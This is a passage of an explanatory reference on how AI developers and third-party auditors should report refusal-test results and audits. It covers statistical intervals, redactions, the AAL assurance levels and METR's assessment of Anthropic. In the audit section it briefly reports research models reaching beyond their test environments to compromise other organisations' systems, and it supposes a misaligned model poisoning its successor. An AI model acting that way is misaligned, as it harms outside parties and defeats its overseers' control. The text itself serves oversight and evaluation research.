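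| Scoring | Exclusions and rescoring | Whether anyone removed or changed inconvenient results | No exclusions; specialists rescored the 20 disputes; nobody re-read the 376 that both annotators passed |
| Reliability | Items and groups | How much independent information the test contains | 400 prompts: 40 requests with 10 variations each |
| Reliability | Runs per item | Whether the same prompts fail every time | One |
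| Reliability | Interval and method | How much the rate could change with new requests | 0.8% to 7.4%; Wilson's formula, adjusted for grouping |
| Generalization | How the developer chose the prompts | Whether they were easy, or part of the model's training | Staff wrote them from a brief; none used in training |
| Generalization | Universe claimed | Which requests the rate is supposed to describe | Single messages in English, written to the same brief |
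| Generalization | Results by category | Whether the average hides a serious weakness | Unsafe responses per 100: fraud 5, harassment 3, cybercrime 2, weapons 0 |
| Generalization | Exact system tested | Whether the result applies to the product | Release version, default settings, normal filters, no tools |
| Generalization | A refuting result | Whether the claim could have failed | None set before this test |

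The last entry is a serious weakness, and the developer should admit it. If the developer had adopted the 0.5% limit suggested earlier for fraud, the result of 5 in 100 would be ten times that limit. A developer that chose its limit after seeing this result might easily persuade itself that 5% is tolerable.

Writing down the limit would also have made it clear that the test was too small. To show with 95% confidence that the fraud rate is below 0.5%, the developer would need about 600 independent fraud prompts and no failures. It has 10 fraud requests, each in 10 versions. The weapons test is also too small. It had no failures in 100 prompts, but if each of the 10 weapons requests counts as a single observation, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

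### From "safe to release" to a claim the data support

Using only the entries in the table, the developer could replace "safe to release" with the following:

> We sent the chatbot 400 single messages in English, based on 40 harmful requests that our staff wrote. At least 10 of its responses (2.5%) were unsafe. They came from three requests, one each about fraud, harassment and cybercrime. For similar requests, we estimate that between 0.8% and 7.4% of responses would be unsafe. The test was too small to show how often the chatbot would help with weapons. We have not tested repeated attempts, longer conversations or other languages.

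The words "at least" are there because nobody re-read the 376 responses that both annotators passed. The interval includes rates well above 3%, so a company with a 3% limit couldn't claim to have met it.

The developer may still decide to release the model, but the claim that release is acceptable is separate and needs its own safety case. The developer should state the reasoning for release next to the test result and name the person who accepted the remaining risk. Readers could then disagree with the decision without disputing the 2.5% measurement.

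Many readers will skip the longer version, so a company can reasonably put a shorter sentence in its summary, such as "The chatbot gave unsafe responses to about 2.5% of our harmful test prompts". This leaves out a lot but doesn't imply anything false about other users or other harms.

### Objections

Some items could help people do harm if a report disclosed them in detail. A rubric for nerve agents might list the steps that make instructions usable, and a description of a successful jailbreak shows others how to repeat it. ISED advises evaluators to withhold such material from the public and to share it, where appropriate, with governments or the model's developer. One of STREAM's model answers blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see the kind of question and its difficulty.

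Most of the proposed minimum, however, is harmless to publish. Knowing how often two annotators disagreed, for example, would not help anyone build a weapon. A developer should therefore withhold specific details rather than whole items, describe what it removed, and explain why. An outside body can confirm that the missing details support the claim. Readers should be suspicious if a developer redacts the judge's error rate.

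Under the proposed minimum, developers would disclose how they chose their prompts but not the prompts themselves. This addresses another objection, that published prompts end up in the training data of later models and ruin the test. Publishing one sample question per category would add little risk and help readers a great deal. ISED suggests that evaluators keep part of a test private and compare results on the private and published parts. It notes that they may have to withhold a large proportion, because developers can generate new training examples from the published part.

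A developer has all the prompts in its own refusal test and could train its model on them, or on close variations, without publishing anything. This is a bigger worry than a leak, so the report's entry about training is more informative than a statement that the prompts were kept secret. An outsider would have to check that entry, because the developer may not know everything in its training data.

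The objection that disclosure takes too much work is stronger for some items than for others. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that a company which already runs rigorous evaluations would need little extra work, and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The proposed minimum requires more work if the developer has never checked its judge. At five minutes a response, two people would need a combined 67 hours or so to label 400 responses, and three specialists would need a combined five hours or so for the 20 disputes. Running each prompt four more times would produce 1,600 extra responses, which the judge could score automatically.

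Those costs are small for a company that trains frontier models, but precise error rates for every category would take far more work, so the minimum is whatever counts the developer has. Readers can see that "missed 2 of 2" is a poor estimate. Small organisations may still find this difficult, and ISED's suggestion that disclosure should be proportionate to risk seems right. STREAM similarly allows a developer to give less detail about what a test's scores would mean if it states that the test was not central to its safety assessment. A developer that does this can't fairly quote the test in its announcement.

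A harder objection to answer is that companies may learn to fill in every row of a checklist without making their evaluations any better. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But under their rules, a report could get full credit for explaining why nobody had checked the judge. The proposed minimum includes counts partly for this reason. A developer can easily call agreement "high" when the counts are 376, 8, 12 and 4, but would find it hard to persuade a careful reader of that if the report printed them.

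A developer that reports counts could still run five tests and publish only the best one, or choose categories in which its judge does well. An honest developer may also look worse than a vague competitor because it has published its failures. Common rules would reduce that disadvantage, which is a reason for lawmakers or large customers to require at least the scoring items.

Researchers could test whether the minimum disclosures would help readers. They could take several safety reports, plant a flaw in each evaluation, such as a judge that misses one kind of harm, and prepare versions of each report with and without the proposed items. If reviewers found no more of the planted flaws in the fuller versions, the extra disclosure wouldn't be worth the effort.

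## What a third-party audit should verify and disclose at minimum

Readers of even the fullest safety report have to trust the developer's numbers. They can recalculate an interval from the published counts, but they can't tell whether the counts are correct or whether the developer ran other tests and left them out. An outside auditor could check both. However, the auditor usually sees evidence that the public can't, so readers have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. Whether this is an improvement depends on how far private access for experts can replace public evidence.

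### The case for confidential access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more documents won't be enough, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Financial auditors handle this problem by examining a company's private records and publishing a conclusion that investors can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to see the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and records of safety decisions, and to interview staff. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

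Anthropic gives similar reasons for its own policy in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's.

Access inside a company can also reveal problems that tests of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could try to poison its successor long before release, and that much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its models. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, describes incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached beyond their test environments and compromised other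 organisations' systems. The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, and outsiders had no way to discover or verify them.

An audit could range from a week with a finished model to several months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
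|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
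| AAL-4 | The same, and whether the company has deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Below AAL-4, an auditor can't rule out serious deception. After a review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so their employers could benefit if companies adopted the paper's proposals.

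### Access is not evidence

Outsiders often get much less than Brundage and colleagues recommend. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

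Better access would not be enough either. After key companies had committed to letting evaluators into their operations, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) raised the question of how to make sure the results are useful. In the invented example, the developer could give an auditor access to all 400 responses, but readers would get evidence only when the auditor reported how many responses it re-read, what rubric it used and how many it found unsafe.

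Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. Cotra writes that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, it becomes easier to tell which are competent, and harder for companies to get away with using overly friendly ones. Cotra also doubts there is much to verify yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute.

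Cotra's distinction between honesty and judgment seems to be the right basis for deciding what an audit can keep private. For many questions of fact, such as whether the developer tested the version it released, an honest auditor can check the records privately, and readers need little more than the answer. But readers need to know how the auditor made the judgments that connect those facts to a claim, such as whether half a recipe for a poison counts as "unsafe" or how much weight to give five measurements that disagree, because another competent auditor might judge differently.

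### OpenAI's rules for assessors

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI lists six things a third-party evaluation report should describe, subject to security and confidentiality: the claim, the task content, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The claim matters most, because it determines which test is suitable. To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget. To show that safeguards work, they should attack them as hard as the relevant adversary would.

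The list is useful, but it omits agreement between raters, statistical uncertainty, funding and redactions. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or claims about what a model tends to do. OpenAI has separately published information about the confidentiality and publication terms in its agreements with outside testers.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a document with four areas for assessment and seven principles. Constantin reports that one area is safety cases, where assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. Another is safeguards against misuse. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

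It is reasonable for an auditor to give a developer time to fix a problem when publishing it would show attackers what to do, as security researchers often do with software companies. But if the report gives only the result after the repair, outsiders won't learn that the safeguard failed. The auditor should publish the results from before and after the repair, with dates, and say who tested the repair.

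*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 distinct findings, 179 of which met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings that it could track, with binding action in only one case.

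These figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the problems, because a company could have fixed one without saying so. Researchers could check by repeating the original tests on later versions of the same models, although a model might have improved for unrelated reasons. An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the developer for a written response to each finding and publishing the responses.

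### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest recent assessment shows how much the public can learn from a confidential audit. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

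METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main published measurement, from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, was a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

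METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This reason is plausible, since competitors would want to know Anthropic's methods. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

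The access was still clearly worth having. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI that was less than a doubling, but readers could not tell how close to a doubling the private estimate was. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

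The following table applies the four inferences to METR's claim that progress has roughly doubled in speed.

| Inference | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Released models' scores on public benchmarks | Unreleased models' scores, which METR took from Anthropic's records |
| Generalization | How much the estimate changes with the method of analysis or the choice of models | Whether the redacted measures give a similar estimate |
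| Extrapolation | Very little; METR says the link to broader ability is uncertain | The evidence on bottlenecks and forecasts |
| Decision | Whether a given speed-up would cross the threshold in Anthropic's published policy | Whether the speed-up is as large as METR estimates |

Some of the most important data concern unreleased models, and outsiders depend on Anthropic's records for that data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise kept its old pace. That argument no longer works when the unreleased models are included.

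METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team could have read it differently. This is a stronger reason to publish it than any suspicion about METR's honesty. METR's summary might have been enough if the evidence had clearly supported one interpretation.

METR's openness about the process is worth copying. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Without these disclosures, readers might have thought the assessment was broader and more independent than it was. METR adds that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it isn't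 ideal for the auditor and the developer to settle redactions between themselves.

### What the auditor should do

The minimum below is again this reference's own proposal. For any test result that supports a safety claim, the auditor should:

1. Obtain the score for every item, and a list of every safety test the developer ran on the model.
2. Rescore a random sample of responses independently.
3. Run prompts that the developer has never seen.
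4. Recompute the rate and its margin of error.

An audit should verify and disclose item-level scores, because a total can conceal simple mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it judged the report's own evidence inadequate. The audit should also disclose the list of tests run, so that readers can check whether the developer left any out of its report.

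**Rescoring.** The auditor's raters shouldn't see the earlier labels. In the invented example they could re-read all 400 responses in about 33 hours, so sampling would save little. It matters more for large tests. Suppose a judge scores 100,000 responses and flags 2,000. The auditor takes a random 100 of the flagged responses and finds 75 unsafe, then takes a random 300 of the others and finds 3 unsafe. The estimated number of unsafe responses is:

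0.75 × 2,000 + 0.01 × 98,000 = 2,480

The rate is therefore about 2.5%, and the judge caught about 60% of the unsafe responses. If the auditor had sampled only flagged responses, it would have put the rate at 1.5%. With only three cases in 300, sampling uncertainty alone means the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 4.3%.

To check whether the developer trained its model on the test, the auditor can have its own writers produce 400 separate requests from the developer's brief and withhold them from the developer. If the model gives unsafe responses to 24 of them (6%), the 95% interval is 4.1% to 8.8%, so the rate is very probably above the company's 3% limit. The developer's own test couldn't establish this.

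The new requests might be harder, though. To check, the auditor can run both sets on another company's model, which is unlikely to have trained on either. If that model does equally well on both, difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, and training on the test becomes more likely.

The auditor should recalculate the error rate and its uncertainty interval from its own labels, account for groups of similar prompts, and report results separately for each kind of harm. It should then say whether the developer's claim still holds.

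### What the auditor should publish

The last column of the table describes an invented audit of the invented developer.

| Item | What readers can't judge without it | Entry for the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which inferences the auditor examined | Scoring and generalization; nothing on real use |
| Time | How thorough the audit could have been | Three people for two weeks |
| Access | How far the auditor relied on the developer's word | All responses and labels, the list of tests and the release version; the developer refused a request for users' conversations |
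| Funding and conflicts | Whether the auditor had a reason to be lenient | Fixed fee, paid in advance; no auditor owns shares in the developer |
| Redactions | Whether the missing material matters | The wording of 12 weapons prompts; no published figure depends on it |
| Rescoring | Whether the developer's scores are correct | 12 of the original 400 responses were unsafe; the developer had counted 10 |
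| Held-back prompts | Whether the rate holds for new requests | 24 of 400 were unsafe (6%; interval 4.1% to 8.8%) |
| Disagreements | Whether the developer accepts the findings | The developer says that two of the 12 responses contain only harmless public information; the auditor disagrees |
| Expiry | Whether the findings still apply | They lapse if the developer changes the model or its filters |

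The expiry entry follows Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that audit findings should state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. If the developer disputes a finding, the auditor should print the developer's reasons so that readers can judge the dispute.

Most disclosures need only a sentence or two. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by saying that it is fairly lightweight and relies solely on Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but made no redactions. These few statements help readers judge how much to rely on the review. METR staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, according to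 a METR (2025) progress report.

### Attesting to what stays secret

When a developer withholds a detail, the auditor can sign an attestation that it has seen the detail and that the detail supports a particular sentence in the report. A useful attestation describes the kind of material withheld, what the auditor checked, and whether the conclusion would change without that material. For example, "We read the 12 withheld prompts, and each asks for help with a chemical weapon" gives readers most of the information they need, while "We reviewed confidential evidence and agree with the developer" gives them almost none.

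Attestation works well when the conclusion doesn't depend on the missing material. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the published version left out, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. In the Anthropic assessment, by contrast, the redacted material was the main basis for the conclusions, so readers had to accept METR's interpretation of the evidence as well as its description.

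The developer can also publish a hash of a withheld file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed. This would stop a developer from quietly replacing its prompts after the audit, but it wouldn't show that the prompts were any good.

Auditors also need to keep their test prompts secret. If they send held-back prompts through the developer's ordinary service, the developer can record them and train on them, so the auditors can safely use each prompt only once. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that external evaluation has to protect both sides' privacy. One solution is for the auditor to keep the data and run the developer's system itself. NIST has long tested face-recognition software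 this way, using sequestered data, which are photographs that the companies never see.

An AI developer may be unwilling to hand over a valuable model, even to a government institute. The evaluation could instead run inside a sealed computer system, where the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't read the prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments. Sealing the test protects the prompts, but people still need to be able to read the responses to score them correctly.

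### Whether two auditors would agree

An audit is a kind of rating, so its reliability depends on whether another auditor would have reached the same result. Little evidence exists on how often auditors agree. Brinsa attributes the estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that even one team was not unanimous. OpenAI expects several assessors to review different parts of its safety cases according to their expertise. This uses scarce experts efficiently, but their agreement can't be checked unless at least two of them examine the same evidence.

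A study could give two teams the same access to, say, 12 completed evaluations and prevent them from talking to each other. Each team would list the faults it found, estimate the rate of unsafe responses and say whether the developer's claim holds. The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 8 faults, the second finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists. If the teams work independently and every fault is equally easy to find, the estimated total is:

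8 × 6 / 4 = 12

Together the teams have found 10 different faults, so about 2 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method underestimates the number of faults if both teams tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they have similar training. So the organisers should also plant some faults, such as a failed test missing from the developer's report, and count how many each team finds.

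Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. This body would be well placed to run this study because it could require access that a university team would have to negotiate. The study would be expensive, since METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks and a second team would presumably need as many. Anthropic could begin with METR's assessment, giving another group the same unredacted files and asking it to estimate the speed-up. The redactions would be easier to accept if the new estimate were also close to 2, but if it were 1.2, readers would have good reason to insist on seeing more of the evidence.
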